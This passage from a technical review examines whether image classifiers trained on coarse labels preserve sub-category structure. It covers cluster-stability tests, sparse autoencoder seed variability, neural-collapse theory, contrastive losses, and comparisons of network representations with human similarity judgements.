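However, stability alone doesn't prove that the clusters are real or that their number is right. The 2010 review gives an example with three clusters, two of which lie closer together. If k-means is set to find two clusters and always finds the best solution, it merges the close pair every time, so the result is perfectly stable even though the number of clusters is wrong. The stability comes from an asymmetry in the data, much as it does for the elongated cloud.

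The experimenter can check whether a given amount of stability is surprising by repeating the whole procedure on data with no clusters, usually the shuffled activations described earlier. The real groups should be clearly more stable than the shuffled ones. Both tests need the same number of clusters, because stability falls as that number grows, even in data without structure. This drop may also affect comparisons between seeds when each class has many small clusters.

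Shuffling isn't enough for an elongated cloud, though. Suppose two activations rise and fall together, so that the cars form a long diagonal band with no gap. Shuffling removes the correlation and turns the band into a round cloud, which k-means cuts at a different angle each time. The split in the real data then looks much more stable than the split in the null data, and the test wrongly suggests two groups.

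A better comparison is artificial data drawn from a single bell-shaped cloud with the same averages and covariances as the real activations. This data keeps the long band but has no gap, so k-means should split it just as reliably. If the groups in the real automobile activations are no more stable than those in the artificial data, they are probably pieces of a gradient. This comparison also has limits, since real activations can form a curved or lopsided cloud without containing separate groups.

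Von Luxburg recommends discarding completely unstable solutions but is much more cautious about the rest. At the time, she knew of no convincing comparison of the many versions of these tests. In her experience, correcting the scores with null data often made no difference, though she hadn't studied this thoroughly.

### Small changes to the picture

The remaining test keeps the network and the cluster centres fixed and slightly alters the picture. Kroeger and Bindschaedler (2025) use it in *Cluster Paths*, where they run k-means on the activations at several layers and describe each picture by the sequence of clusters it falls into. The path 2→1→2→4 means a picture is in cluster 2 at the first chosen layer, cluster 1 at the next, and so on.

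Their measure of stability, *path agreement*, compares the path of a picture with the path of an altered copy:

path agreement = 1 − (number of layers where the cluster changes) / (number of layers)

They averaged this over many pictures for a small convolutional network that classifies celebrities' hair as black, blond, brown, grey or bald. Agreement was at least 97% with random pixel noise of standard deviation up to 0.10, 90% at 0.25, and below 40% at 0.50 and above. The network's accuracy at 0.50 was 73%.

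Modest changes of position had a larger effect than light noise. When Kroeger and Bindschaedler combined rotations of up to 10 degrees, shifts of up to 5% of the picture's width and height, and a change of up to 10% in size, agreement was 77.4% and accuracy 90.4%. The paths have four layers, so an average picture changed cluster in nearly one of them. Shifts alone accounted for most of this, with an agreement of 80.6%. (Unaltered pictures score 100% for accuracy here, although the network's test accuracy is about 87%, so the figure presumably counts predictions that stayed the same.)

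Some of these clusters evidently depend on where the face is in the frame, though a type of hair or person should not. A picture near the border between two clusters could also switch clusters after a trivial change, so moderate agreement is compatible with pictures that vary smoothly and don't form separate groups. Path agreement is not corrected for chance. With five equally common clusters in every layer, random assignments would agree 20% of the time.

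The paths divide classes into recognisable kinds of picture. One path for grey hair contains men and women with yellow or pink tints, and another contains men in formal suits. Blond hair splits partly by background, with warm earth tones on one path and stark black or white on another. Kroeger and Bindschaedler named these groups by looking at samples, and they didn't retrain the network to see whether the same paths would appear. High path agreement under noise doesn't show that they would, because it was measured within a single network.

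A second experiment shows that a group can be clear without following the labelled object. Kroeger and Bindschaedler trained a network to tell cats from dogs, and in 90% of cases they added a red patch to the cats and a blue patch to the dogs. Of 10,000 pictures, 4,578 followed one path, all but two with a blue patch, and 4,572 followed another that was almost entirely red. Someone who looked only at the labels would have named these two groups "dogs" and "cats". The third path had 847 pictures, with patches of mixed colours and about as many cats as dogs.

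### Sparse autoencoders with different seeds

Sparse autoencoders also learn different features from different random seeds, even when the network they are trained on stays the same. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained pairs of autoencoders on activations from language models. The two autoencoders in each pair received the same data in the same order and differed only in their random starting weights.

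They matched the features of the two autoencoders one to one, choosing the matching with the highest average *cosine similarity*, which is 1 when two features point in the same direction and 0 when they are perpendicular. A feature counted as shared if its encoder and decoder directions both matched the same feature in the other autoencoder, each with a similarity of at least 0.7. This threshold allows an angle of up to about 46 degrees, which is much closer than random directions, since those are almost always close to perpendicular in a space of hundreds of dimensions.

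For Pythia 160M, a small language model, 42% of about 33,000 features were shared. For an autoencoder with 131,000 features on the larger Llama 3 8B, the figure was 30%. When nine autoencoders were trained on Pythia with different seeds, about 35% of the features in one appeared in none of the other eight. Many unshared features still had clear explanations, so a clear explanation doesn't guarantee that a feature will reappear. Paulo and Belrose found that larger autoencoders overlapped less and that longer training increased the overlap. The popular TopK design, which keeps only a fixed number of the largest activations, was also less stable than the ReLU design.

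In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 autoencoders, each with 16,384 features and a different seed, on one layer of GPT-2. They then counted how often each feature of one autoencoder had a close match in the others. On average, a feature had a match in about 75% of them. Most features reappeared in nearly every run, a smaller group appeared in almost none, and relatively few were in between. The average was higher than in the 2025 experiments, perhaps because the autoencoders were smaller and the matching rule was looser, among other differences.

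Removing the features that reappeared harmed the reconstruction and GPT-2's predictions far more than removing unstable features, even though Gerasimov and colleagues removed four times as many unstable ones to compensate for how rarely they are active. However, *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) concludes that good functional behaviour doesn't guarantee reproducible features.

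The unstable features changed individually from seed to seed, but together they occupied a similar region of the activation space. Gerasimov and colleagues trained a classifier to recognise unstable features by their direction, and it worked almost as well on another seed as on the one it was trained on. They explain this as each run dividing up a shared region differently, much as k-means can cut the same round cloud of points at different angles. However, by their measure the region fills about 60% of the available dimensions, so two such regions would overlap considerably by chance.

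These experiments all use language models, so the percentages may not apply to image classifiers. But an autoencoder trained on a classifier's activations also starts from random weights, so its features may also differ between runs. If one autoencoder has a feature that responds to vans, it is worth training a second on the same activations before retraining the classifier. If the second one lacks that feature, a linear probe can test whether vans are still decodable from the activations, and they may well be, since the activations haven't changed.

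## Theory of why training keeps sub-categories apart

The cross-entropy loss doesn't depend on sub-categories, so whether they stay apart or merge must depend on the images, the starting weights or how gradient descent changes the weights. Most proofs of neural collapse leave out the images, so they can't explain why deer and trucks that share a label stay apart while crabs and lobsters that share a label mix.

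### Proofs that leave out the pictures

These proofs use the *unconstrained feature model*, which treats the last-layer representation of each training picture as a list of numbers that the optimizer can set directly. It minimises

(1/n) Σ_i loss(W h_i + b, y_i) + λ_W ‖W‖² + λ_H Σ_i ‖h_i‖²

where n is the number of training pictures, y_i is the label of picture i, and the two λs set the strength of the penalties on large values. The pixels don't appear anywhere in the formula.

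The best solution is collapsed, meaning that all automobiles have the same representation. Suppose a van and a sports car, both labelled "automobile", have different representations. Replacing both with their average can't raise the total cross-entropy loss on the two pictures, because for a fixed W the loss is convex in h. It also lowers the penalty on the squared lengths of the representations, so any solution that separates two automobiles can be improved.

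The argument would work just as well if one of the pictures labelled "automobile" showed a frog. A real network can't freely average two pictures' representations, because the same weights compute the representations of every picture. *Neural collapse with unconstrained features* (2020), an early paper on the model, states that the model has "no hope of generalizing to a test set", since it defines representations only for the training pictures.

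*On the Optimization Landscape of Neural Collapse under MSE Loss* (2022) defends the simplification with random-label experiments, in which large networks fit the labels and collapse regardless of what the pictures show. The random splits of CIFAR-10 classes fit this pattern less well, because the two halves of each class stayed closer to each other than to other classes. *An Unconstrained Layer-Peeled Perspective on Neural Collapse* (2021) removes the penalties and shows that gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps, still leads to collapsed solutions. The result is robust within the model, but the model doesn't include sub-categories that collapse could erase.

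Including the input images in the theory does not guarantee that sub-categories stay separate. Wu and Mondelli included the data in their 2025 analysis, and for well-separated classes they obtained both within-class collapse and a vanishing test loss.

### Four clusters and two labels

Yang and colleagues proved a result in the other direction, Theorem 7.1 of their 2023 paper, for artificial data. The data form four equally large clusters, and point i in cluster p is

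x_i = μ_p + ξ_i

The cluster means μ_p are perpendicular to each other and all have length τ. The noise ξ_i has standard deviation κ in each of d dimensions, so its length is about κ√d. Clusters 1 and 2 share the label +1, and clusters 3 and 4 share the label −1.

The network has one hidden layer, and its output is the sum of the hidden activations, f(x) = Σ_r σ(w_r·x). Gradient descent trains the hidden weights w_r, while the output weights stay fixed at 1. The activation function σ(z) equals z³/3 between −1 and 1 and continues as a straight line on either side. The loss is −y f(x)/2, so its derivative with respect to f(x) has the same size for every point, even after the network classifies that point correctly.

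Early in training, one step with learning rate η changes a neuron's weights by

Δw = (η/2n) Σ_i y_i (w·x_i)² x_i

Points labelled +1 pull the neuron towards themselves and points labelled −1 push it away. The squared term makes a point's influence larger if the neuron already responds to it strongly.

For a point in cluster 1, the neuron's input is the sum of a = w·μ_1, which the whole cluster shares, and e_i = w·ξ_i, which comes from that point's own noise. While the noise part is small, each step changes them by roughly

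Δa ≈ (η/2) (1/4) τ² a²

Δe_i ≈ (η/2) (1/n) κ²d a²

A quarter of all the points contain μ_1, and their pulls add up. The noise of different points is nearly perpendicular in high dimensions, so mainly point i itself pulls along ξ_i. Dividing one change by the other gives

Δe_i / Δa ≈ (4/n) (κ√d / τ)²

With 400 points and noise vectors a tenth as long as the cluster means, the noise part grows 10,000 times more slowly than the shared part. Neurons therefore align with the cluster means much faster than with the noise, and points from the same cluster keep similar representations.

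Two clusters with the same label stay apart because of the random starting weights. The update for a has the approximate solution

a(t) = 1 / ( 1/a(0) − ητ²t/8 )

where t counts the training steps. Suppose a neuron starts with an input of 0.1 for cluster 1 and −0.1 for cluster 2. By the time the first has doubled to 0.2, the second has only moved to −0.067. The neuron now responds to cluster 1 and hardly at all to cluster 2, although both clusters have the same label and pull in the same direction.

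Because the means are perpendicular, a neuron's starting inputs for the two clusters are independent. So about a quarter of the neurons start out positive for cluster 1 and negative for cluster 2, and about another quarter start with the reverse. The proof requires only an eighth of the neurons to start with the first pattern by a large enough margin. The conclusion is that the representations of two points from cluster 1 are much closer together than those of a point from cluster 1 and a point from cluster 2.

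One step of the published proof appears to be wrong as written. It bounds the difference between two cubes by a constant times the cube of the difference, which fails when the two numbers are large and close together. A standard bound would narrow the gap between the clusters but probably not remove it.

A more serious limitation is that the conclusion already holds before training. Under the theorem's conditions, the noise is much shorter than the means, so the raw points already form tight clusters, and a network with random weights keeps them tight. The theorem therefore shows that early training preserves clusters already obvious in the input. It doesn't explain how training could create clusters from pixels, where two photographs of the same kind of boat may have little in common.

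### How far the theorem reaches

Perpendicular means are a reasonable model of deer and trucks, but less so of vans and sports cars, which share wheels, windows and roads. If two means had a cosine of 0.9 instead of 0, a neuron's starting inputs for them would be strongly correlated, and only about 7% of neurons would start out positive for the first and negative for the second. At a cosine of 0.99, the figure would be about 2%. So similar sub-categories would have far fewer neurons to keep them apart.

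The conditions also require the number of training points to be much smaller than the cube root of the input dimension d. For CIFAR-10, that cube root is about 14.5, while the training set has 50,000 pictures.

Yang and colleagues give an example that satisfies the conditions as d grows: κ = 1, τ = d^0.52 and n = d^0.32. One condition says that c = 8κ√d/τ must be much smaller than n^(1/2) d^(−1/6). Substituting the example gives

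8 d^(−0.02) < d^(−0.0067), or d^(0.0133) > 8

which holds only when d exceeds 8^75, or about 5 × 10^67. The detailed version of the theorem also requires c to be at most 1/8, which raises the minimum to about 2 × 10^90. Even then the guarantee is empty, because the proof's bound on the probability of failure stays above 1 until d passes roughly 10^333.

These numbers reflect the proof technique and one choice of exponents. Yang and colleagues' simulations produced separate clusters with 4,000 points and only 512 inputs, so the effect doesn't need such large inputs. But the theorem can't explain why ResNet-18 separates deer from trucks, because that experiment doesn't come close to meeting any of the theorem's conditions.

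The theorem also covers only early training. The proof stops while the inputs to σ are still small enough for the cubic formula, and the simplified loss approximates the usual one only while the outputs are small. Neural collapse happens much later, after the network fits its training labels, so the theorem does not show whether the clusters survive the collapse.

### Neurons that learn an average

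The activation function may matter even more. Min and Vidal (2024), in *Can Implicit Bias Imply Adversarial Robustness?*, studied almost the same data, with perpendicular sub-category centres and two labels, but reached the opposite conclusion for a shallow network with ordinary ReLU activations. They conjecture that after long training from small starting weights, every active neuron points along the average of all the sub-category centres in one class.

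If a class has two perpendicular centres of length one, a neuron of length one pointing along their average responds to each with 1/√2, or 0.71. The hidden layer then gives both sub-categories the same representation, apart from noise. The network still classifies new points accurately, so the labelled task doesn't require it to tell the sub-categories apart.

Min and Vidal also studied a modified activation, which for inputs of length one is

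ReLU(w·x) · cos(w, x)^(p−1)

where p = 1 gives ordinary ReLU. For p of at least 3, but not too large, they conjecture that each neuron settles on a single sub-category centre.

The activations differ in how strongly each point influences a neuron's weights during training. ReLU has a slope of 1 for every point that activates the neuron, so a neuron that responds strongly to one sub-category and weakly to another is influenced equally by both. With the modified activation, or the cubic one in Theorem 7.1, the sub-category that the neuron already matches best has the most influence. The cubic activation therefore favours specialised neurons in a way that ReLU doesn't.

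Min and Vidal support the conjecture with partial proofs and experiments on shallow networks. ResNet-18 separated deer from trucks even though it uses ReLU, so the conjecture evidently doesn't carry over directly to deep networks. The earlier layers of a deep network may compute features that separate the two kinds before the last layers can average them.

A full theorem from 2025 covers classes whose members resemble each other. Min, Zhu and Vidal (2025), in *Neural Collapse under Gradient Flow on Shallow ReLU Networks*, assume that any two inputs with the same label are positively correlated and any two with different labels are negatively correlated. In the limit of long training from small starting weights, the representation of every training picture in class k becomes, up to an overall scale,

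h(x) = (s_k u_k·x) φ_k

where φ_k is one fixed direction for the class, u_k is the direction in input space that best separates the class from zero, and s_k is a constant. Every picture in the class lies on the same ray, and only its distance along the ray can vary. Vans and sports cars could remain distinguishable if they differed along u_k, but every other difference between them would vanish. Scaling all representations to length one would remove that last difference too.

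Their assumption excludes the clusters in Theorem 7.1, whose means have zero correlation. Together, the two theorems suggest that dissimilar sub-categories start out separate and similar ones end up merged. But similarity may not be the cause of this difference, because the theorems also differ in activation function, loss and stage of training.

### Common features and rare ones

*Why Fine-grained Labels in Pretraining Benefit Generalization?* (Hong, Cui and colleagues, 2024) analyses the case where the sub-categories in a class share a feature. In the paper's model, a picture is a set of patches. Some patches contain a feature common to the whole class, such as the shape of a cat's ears, some contain a feature of one sub-category, such as the fur of a particular breed, and the rest are noise. The features are all perpendicular to one another and equally strong.

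If a class has k equally frequent sub-categories, the feature they share occurs in all the class's pictures, and the feature specific to each sub-category occurs in only one in k. Before training, a network with random weights responds about equally to both kinds of feature. Gradient descent adds up the contributions from all the pictures, so the neurons that detect the shared feature grow about k times faster than those that detect a specific one.

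Cross-entropy keeps the finer features from catching up later in training, because its gradient fades once the common feature is enough to classify the training pictures confidently. The response to the common feature levels off at order log d, where d is the number of values in a patch, which limits the response to each finer feature to at most order log(d)/k. Hong and colleagues assume that k grows faster than log d, so this response shrinks towards zero as d grows.

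The network then classifies ordinary pictures almost perfectly but often fails on hard ones that lack the common feature, such as a close-up of fur that doesn't show the ears. When Hong and colleagues train the network with fine labels, the common and finer features appear equally often within each labelled class, so the network learns both and classifies the hard pictures correctly.

Despite the apparent conflict, the theorem may be consistent with the evidence that networks trained on coarse labels keep much of the finer information. CIFAR-100's broad classes have only five sub-categories each, and a response five times weaker is not close to zero. A linear probe could also read a weak response if the noise in that direction is even weaker. The theorem is about the network's own outputs, and its model fixes the output weights at 1, so the network can't amplify a weak feature in its last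 step.

The analysis also assumes that a common feature exists. Unrelated classes such as deer and trucks hardly share one, so the result is compatible with the clear sub-categories in Coarse CIFAR-10 and the shuffled ImageNet hierarchies.

Hong and colleagues trained their model only on ordinary pictures and acknowledge that this exaggerates the effect. They also ran experiments on iNaturalist 2021, a collection of photographs of living things, where the final task was to sort the photographs into 11 broad groups. When they trained a ResNet-34 on finer labels, its error on the broad task fell as the number of fine classes increased to about 1,000, then rose again with more classes. Random fine labels gave the worst results. These findings support the claim that training on fine labels produces useful features, but the experiment measured accuracy on the broad groups, not how much a network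 trained only on broad labels learns about the finer ones.

### A loss that pulls each class together

Cross-entropy doesn't compare two pictures directly, but *supervised contrastive learning* does. It trains a network to give pictures with the same label similar representations and pictures with different labels dissimilar ones. Chen, Fu and colleagues (2022), in *Perfectly Balanced*, write the loss for picture i as

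loss = −(1/|P|) Σ_{p∈P} log( s(i,p) / ( s(i,p) + Σ_{q∈N} s(i,q) ) )

Here P contains the other pictures with the same label, N contains the pictures with different labels, and s(i,j) = exp(h_i·h_j / T), where all representations have length one and T is a constant. The loss falls whenever the representations of two pictures with the same label, such as a van and a sports car, move closer together and nothing else changes. At its minimum, all pictures in a class have the same representation, which researchers call *class collapse*.

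Chen and colleagues prove that a collapsed representation does as badly as possible when a classifier has to separate sub-categories by a clear margin. Adding a loss term that pushes pictures within a class away from each other isn't enough to fix this, because the combined loss doesn't change if two automobiles swap places in the representation. It therefore can't favour an arrangement that groups vans with vans over one that scatters them among the sports cars. Chen and colleagues give an example in which two spread-out arrangements differed by 35.4 percentage points in how well they transferred to finer classes.

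Something other than the loss has to tie a picture's position to its content. A sufficiently smooth network would do this by giving similar pictures similar representations, but Chen and colleagues found that modern networks aren't very smooth. Using altered copies of each picture worked better, as did an autoencoder that had to reconstruct the pictures within each class. Their full method, which combines the spreading term with the autoencoder, improved transfer from coarse to fine classes by an average of 11.1 points across five datasets.

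The same objection applies to the theory in *A Theoretical Framework for Preventing Class Collapse in Supervised Contrastive Learning* (2025), which derives how much variance within classes remains at the optimum and which training settings keep it above zero. Its formulas matched measurements on synthetic and real data, but variance within the automobile class doesn't measure whether the vans are grouped together.

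### Simplicity bias

Many networks can fit the same training labels equally well, and gradient descent tends to find simpler ones, a tendency called *simplicity bias*. Xue, Joshi and colleagues (2023) use this bias in *Which Features are Learnt by Contrastive Learning?* to explain why class collapse extends to new pictures.

They analyse a linear model with data that could represent dogs and cats, each either fluffy or not. The labels give only the species. Every model that minimises their version of the supervised contrastive loss collapses the training pictures of each species into a single representation, but some do not collapse new pictures. When the data has many more dimensions than there are training pictures, a model can respond to fluffiness and still use the random noise in each training picture to cancel that response. A new picture has different noise, which doesn't cancel the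 response, so its representation still reflects whether the animal is fluffy.

The minimiser with the smallest weights behaves differently. It ignores fluffiness altogether, since responding to it requires extra weight and doesn't lower the loss. No linear probe on its representations can then do better than chance at telling fluffy animals from the rest. (That holds exactly when the two kinds are balanced around zero, and approximately otherwise.)

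Xue and colleagues also prove that, under certain conditions, gradient descent learns the finer feature early in training. In their simulations, it later unlearned the feature. They saw the same pattern in a ResNet-18 trained with a supervised contrastive loss on the 20 broad labels of CIFAR-100. A linear probe for the 100 finer classes improved for about 200 passes through the data and then got worse, while accuracy on the broad classes didn't fall.

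The contrastive loss alone gave a fine-class accuracy of 26.1%, not far above the 20% expected from knowing only the broad class. Adding a loss that matches altered copies of the same picture, without using labels, raised the accuracy to 41.4%.

Xue and colleagues present the link to simplicity bias as a conjecture. They prove that the smallest-weight solution collapses, but not that gradient descent reaches it. Theorists still disagree about which kind of simplicity gradient descent is biased toward for losses of this type.

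Separate features may be the simplest solution for unrelated classes, so simplicity doesn't always lead to collapse. Predicting whether sub-categories survive would require measuring how hard it is for a particular network to compute a shared feature.

### Predictions that would separate the accounts

As of October 2026, no one appears to have proved that sub-categories survive to the end of training in a deep network with the usual cross-entropy loss. The existing theories make different predictions about four things an experimenter can change.

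Most of the accounts predict that similar sub-categories are harder to keep apart, but they differ on dissimilar ones. Under Theorem 7.1, perpendicular clusters stay separate, whereas Min and Vidal conjecture that a shallow ReLU network merges them. Training shallow networks on the same perpendicular clusters with each activation function would test this directly. Gradually adding a shared feature to the clusters would show how similar they can become before the networks merge them.

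In the model of Hong and colleagues, a sub-category that makes up 1% of its class gets about 1% of the common feature's response, and more training doesn't fix this. The update rule behind Theorem 7.1 also makes a rare cluster grow more slowly, but the loss never fades, so the cluster can keep growing. The main merging experiments used equally common classes, so they can't distinguish between these two accounts. An experimenter could merge deer with trucks and remove most of the trucks, then merge two similar classes, such as bicycles and motorcycles, and remove most of the motorcycles. If a shared feature holds rare sub-categories back, the trucks should be much easier to find than the motorcycles.

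Theories differ on how the length of training affects sub-categories. Xue and colleagues predict that fine-class accuracy rises early and then falls. Hong and colleagues predict that a network trained on coarse labels does badly on hard pictures throughout training. Min and colleagues predict a gradual collapse onto one ray per class. A linear probe at regular intervals could distinguish a peak from a steady level. *Explaining Grokking and Information Bottleneck through Neural Collapse Emergence* (2025) gives a theory in which neural collapse progresses on its own timescale, independently of the training loss, so the experimenter can't stop just because the loss has levelled off. Coarse CIFAR-10 still had visible sub-categories after 1,000 passes through the data, which counts against a rapid collapse under cross-entropy, at least for unrelated classes.

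A supervised contrastive loss should merge sub-categories more thoroughly than cross-entropy, because it directly rewards bringing them together. The results so far don't settle this, because the long Coarse CIFAR-10 run used cross-entropy on pairs of unrelated classes, while the ResNet-18 that unlearned its finer classes used a contrastive loss on related classes. Training the same network with each loss on the same images and coarse labels would show how much of the difference comes from the loss.

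## Comparison with human judgements of similarity

When researchers give a cluster a name such as "sailboats", they are guessing what the network distinguishes. A stronger test is to ask people who know nothing about the network how similar pictures are, then check whether the network represents the same pictures as similar. Most of these comparisons have been between categories, such as dogs and trucks, and very few have been within a single category.

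### Comparing two tables of distances

A network's activations and a person's judgements have no common units. *Representational similarity analysis* (RSA) gets around this by comparing distances. The researcher makes a table of how dissimilar every two pictures are in the network, makes another from people's judgements, and checks whether both tables put the pairs in a similar order. For a network, the dissimilarity of pictures i and j is often

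D_ij = 1 − corr(h_i, h_j)

where corr is the correlation between the two lists of activations. The researcher then ranks the pairs in each table from most to least alike and computes Spearman's rank correlation, which without ties is

ρ = 1 − 6 Σ d² / ( n(n² − 1) )

Here n is the number of pairs and d is the difference between a pair's ranks in the two tables. A value of 1 means both tables rank the pairs in the same order, and unrelated orders give about 0.

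Suppose the two tables rank six pairs like this:

| Pair | Rank for people | Rank for the network |
|---|---|---|
| Horse and zebra | 1 | 3 |
| Horse and cat | 2 | 2 |
| Zebra and cat | 3 | 1 |
| Horse and van | 4 | 4 |
| Cat and van | 5 | 5 |
| Zebra and van | 6 | 6 |

The network has the three animal pairs in exactly the wrong order, but ρ is still 0.77 because both tables put the animals far from the van. A high score can therefore come mostly from broad categories. The same seems to be true with real judgements. Jozwik, Kriegeskorte and colleagues (2017) found in *Deep Convolutional Neural Networks Outperform Feature-Based But Not Categorical Models…* that networks explained people's judgements better than a model based on lists of features, but no better than one based on categories.

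### Training on 2 to 64 classes

Mehta and Bonner (2026) made the largest comparison involving coarse labels in *Extremely Coarse Learning Objectives Induce Human-Aligned Representations in AI Vision Models*. To vary the number of classes while keeping everything else the same, they derived new labels for ImageNet's pictures from networks that other groups had already trained. One of these was CLIP, which learned to match pictures with their captions.

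They ran about 1.26 million pictures through CLIP and found the *principal components* of its representations, which are perpendicular directions ordered by how much the pictures vary along them. Splitting the pictures at the median of the first component gave two classes, splitting them at the median of the second as well gave four, and using six components gave 64. With three components, the classes are numbered 0 to 7, and a picture above the first median, below the second and above the third has the binary code 101, which is class 5.

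The first CLIP component separated natural objects from manufactured ones, and the second ranged from large cats to fruit on branches. Each of the eight classes had about 94,000 to 221,000 pictures.

Mehta and Bonner then trained new networks from random weights to predict these labels. The main design resembled AlexNet, and they trained it with three seeds for each number of classes. For comparison, they trained the same design in the same way on ImageNet's 1,000 original labels.

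The human judgements came from THINGS, a collection of pictures of 1,854 kinds of object, called concepts. Some 12,000 people completed about 4.7 million trials, each time choosing the odd one out of three pictures of different concepts. Because people often disagree on this task, no model could match more than about 67% of the choices, according to *Human alignment of neural network representations* (2022). The creators of THINGS had summarised the choices as 66 numbers per concept, and Mehta and Bonner computed the human table from those numbers. They computed the networks' tables from activations averaged over all the pictures of each concept. They chose the best layer of each network on one set of concepts and scored it on another.

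On 380 concepts, the network trained on eight CLIP-derived classes had a rank correlation of 0.576 with human similarity judgements, compared with 0.392 for the network trained on 1,000 classes. Networks trained on coarse labels also scored higher than every ready-made network tested, including CLIP itself. Mehta and Bonner found that training with coarse labels on only ten pictures from each ImageNet class, about 1% of the data, gave a higher score than training with 1,000 classes on all the data. Coarse labels had the same advantage in larger convolutional networks and a vision transformer, though with one seed each.

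These scores don't depend on fitting the networks to the human data, so they avoid the known problem that the best-fitting model may not be the right one. Avitan and Golan (2025) warn of this problem in *Model–Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation*, where they studied twenty vision models after linearly adjusting each to match THINGS judgements.

### Comparisons with brain recordings

Mehta and Bonner also compared the networks with brain scans of eight people looking at natural scenes and electrode recordings from two macaques looking at objects. The scans were functional MRI (fMRI), which measures brain activity indirectly through blood flow. In the high-level visual areas of both species, networks trained on as few as eight classes matched the brain data at least as well as the 1,000-class network did.

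The advantage was less clear with a second method, which reweights a network's activations to predict the response at each point in the scan. Coarse networks with eight classes came close to the 1,000-class network, but they needed 32 classes to match it.

Training made little difference to how well networks matched early visual areas. An untrained network matched the macaques' primary visual cortex better than any trained one did. Some agreement with biology therefore requires no learning, as is also true of the clusters in raw pixels.

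### What the labels pass on

CLIP learned from captions that people wrote, so labels derived from it could pass on human knowledge. An eight-class label carries at most three bits per picture, but everything CLIP learned could affect where the boundaries between classes lie. Mehta and Bonner acknowledge this. The labels are also assigned to individual pictures, so two pictures from the same ImageNet class can get different coarse labels. The eight-class network therefore differs from a 1,000-class network in more than the level of detail in its labels.

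To remove CLIP from the procedure, Mehta and Bonner made eight classes by hand, marking each ImageNet class as natural or manufactured, small enough to hold or larger, and indoor or outdoor. They started with a language model's draft answers and corrected them. Networks trained on the hand-made classes gave qualitatively similar results.

That shows the effect doesn't depend on CLIP, but it only partly addresses the worry about human knowledge. People chose the three questions, and Mehta and Bonner describe distinctions such as natural versus artificial as basic to how the visual cortex is organised. The labels could have led the networks to learn the same distinctions that the human judgements reflect.

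Networks trained on broad classes from WordNet matched human judgements better than the 1,000-class network only when there were at least ten classes, and matched high-level visual cortex better only when there were 57. The choice of classes evidently matters as well as their number.

As a control, Mehta and Bonner shrank the pictures to 64 by 64 pixels and split them along the principal components of the raw pixel values, which gave classes based on properties such as brightness and contrast. Networks trained on these classes matched high-level visual cortex less well than an untrained network did. This also shows that training with few labels is not enough to make a representation resemble the brain's.

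### Broad domains or finer distinctions

None of this yet shows that the eight-class network makes human-like distinctions *within* its classes. The most detailed result is a score for each concept, which Mehta and Bonner calculated by rank-correlating its distances to all the other concepts in the network's table with those in the human table. The eight-class network scored higher than the 1,000-class network for 82% of the concepts, and its average was higher in every broad category, from animals and food to tools and vehicles.

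However, if the eight classes divided the concepts equally, only about 231 of the 1,853 distances in each row would be to concepts in the same class. Most distances in the row for "dog" would be to concepts such as hammers, boats and cakes, so the row's score could rise without any improvement in how the network ranks wolves, foxes and cats by their distance from dogs.

We can estimate how far broad classes alone could take a network. Suppose neural collapse is complete, leaving eight equally spaced points. Suppose also that people judge any two concepts in the same class to be more alike than any two in different classes. If tied pairs share their average rank, the correlation over the whole table is about

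ρ = √( 3p(1 − p) )

where p is the share of pairs that fall within a class. For eight equal classes, p is about 0.125 and ρ is about 0.57, almost the same as the 0.576 that Mehta and Bonner report, though this network contains no information about sub-categories.

Human judgements certainly don't follow eight classes that neatly, so a real collapsed network would score lower. The trained network therefore probably contains some finer structure that people share, but we can't determine how much from the overall score.

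Another result suggests that broad differences matter most. Mehta and Bonner kept only the leading principal components of a coarse network and the 1,000-class network, then compared both with human judgements again. The coarse network, trained here on 64 classes, already matched human judgements better with three components, so at least part of its advantage lies in a few broad dimensions. One possible reason is that collapse towards 1,000 equally spaced points would erase the broad groups people recognise, whereas coarse labels don't require the network to separate beagles from poodles.

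Mehta and Bonner likewise describe their finding as one about broad domains, and they say that fine-grained recognition must require further learning. One could use the THINGS data to test for finer distinctions by correlating only the pairs within each coarse class. That test would still compare only concepts, because averaging the activations over all the pictures of a concept removes pose, colour and everything else that varies among them.

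### People and networks within one category

Comparing networks with people within a category makes sense only if people agree with each other about similarity within that category. An older experiment, *Human Object-Similarity Judgments Reflect and Transcend the Primate-IT Object Representation*, suggests that they do. Nearly all of the 120 correlations between pairs of participants were significantly above zero. Shared categories alone could have produced that agreement, so the researchers repeated the analysis within categories and found that participants still agreed within most of them. But one participant sorted the objects by shape instead of category, and resembled simple image-based models more than the other participants.

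Suitable pictures have existed since at least 2017, when *Evaluating (and improving) the correspondence between deep neural networks and human representations* compared networks with human similarity ratings within several single domains, including automobiles. The automobile comparison is close to the question about vans and sports cars.

The best recent evidence comes from *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels* (Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues, 2024), in which 473 people chose the odd one out of three pictures. Some trios spanned broadly different categories, some required subtle distinctions within one category, and some tested the boundary between classes. A network's choice was the picture left over after removing the two with the most similar representations. Random selection would match people's choices a third of the time.

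Within a category, all but one of the networks matched people's majority choice in 46.0% to 57.7% of trios. DINOv1, a vision transformer trained without labels, matched it in 62.9%. An individual person matched the majority of the others 65.9% of the time. The lowest-scoring network, a vision transformer trained as a classifier, was about 39% of the way from chance to human agreement, while DINOv1 was about 91% of the way.

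Networks make some of the same distinctions within categories as people do, and DINOv1 shows that this doesn't require labels. The classifier's score is harder to interpret for sub-categories, because a category in this experiment, such as dogs, can cover several classes that the classifier learned to separate. Some of its agreement with people may therefore come from its labels.

Across broad categories, the same classifier scored only 36.1%, barely above chance, while people agreed with each other 61.9% of the time. Relative to human agreement, it did better within categories than between them. Muttenthaler and colleagues conclude that networks capture similarity among closely related things much better than the broad organisation of human concepts. This fits the idea that the coarse networks' advantage on THINGS comes mainly from their broad structure, which ordinary classifiers seem to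 lack.

Agreement within categories is also less complete than it appears from the percentages. Muttenthaler and colleagues used people's response times to measure their uncertainty, and compared these with how close each network's three similarities were to one another. Within categories, the correlations were only 0.05 to 0.16. A network may often pick the same picture as people, but its similarities are mostly not nearly tied on the trios that people find difficult.

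*Evaluating alignment between humans and neural network representations in image-based learning tasks* (2023) compared how closely networks matched people on several tests. Networks that matched people closely on its category-learning tasks also tended to do so on THINGS, with correlations of 0.54 and 0.61. Scores on these tasks did not correlate with scores on a test of fine-grained choices, so a high score for broad similarity is poor evidence of agreement about details.

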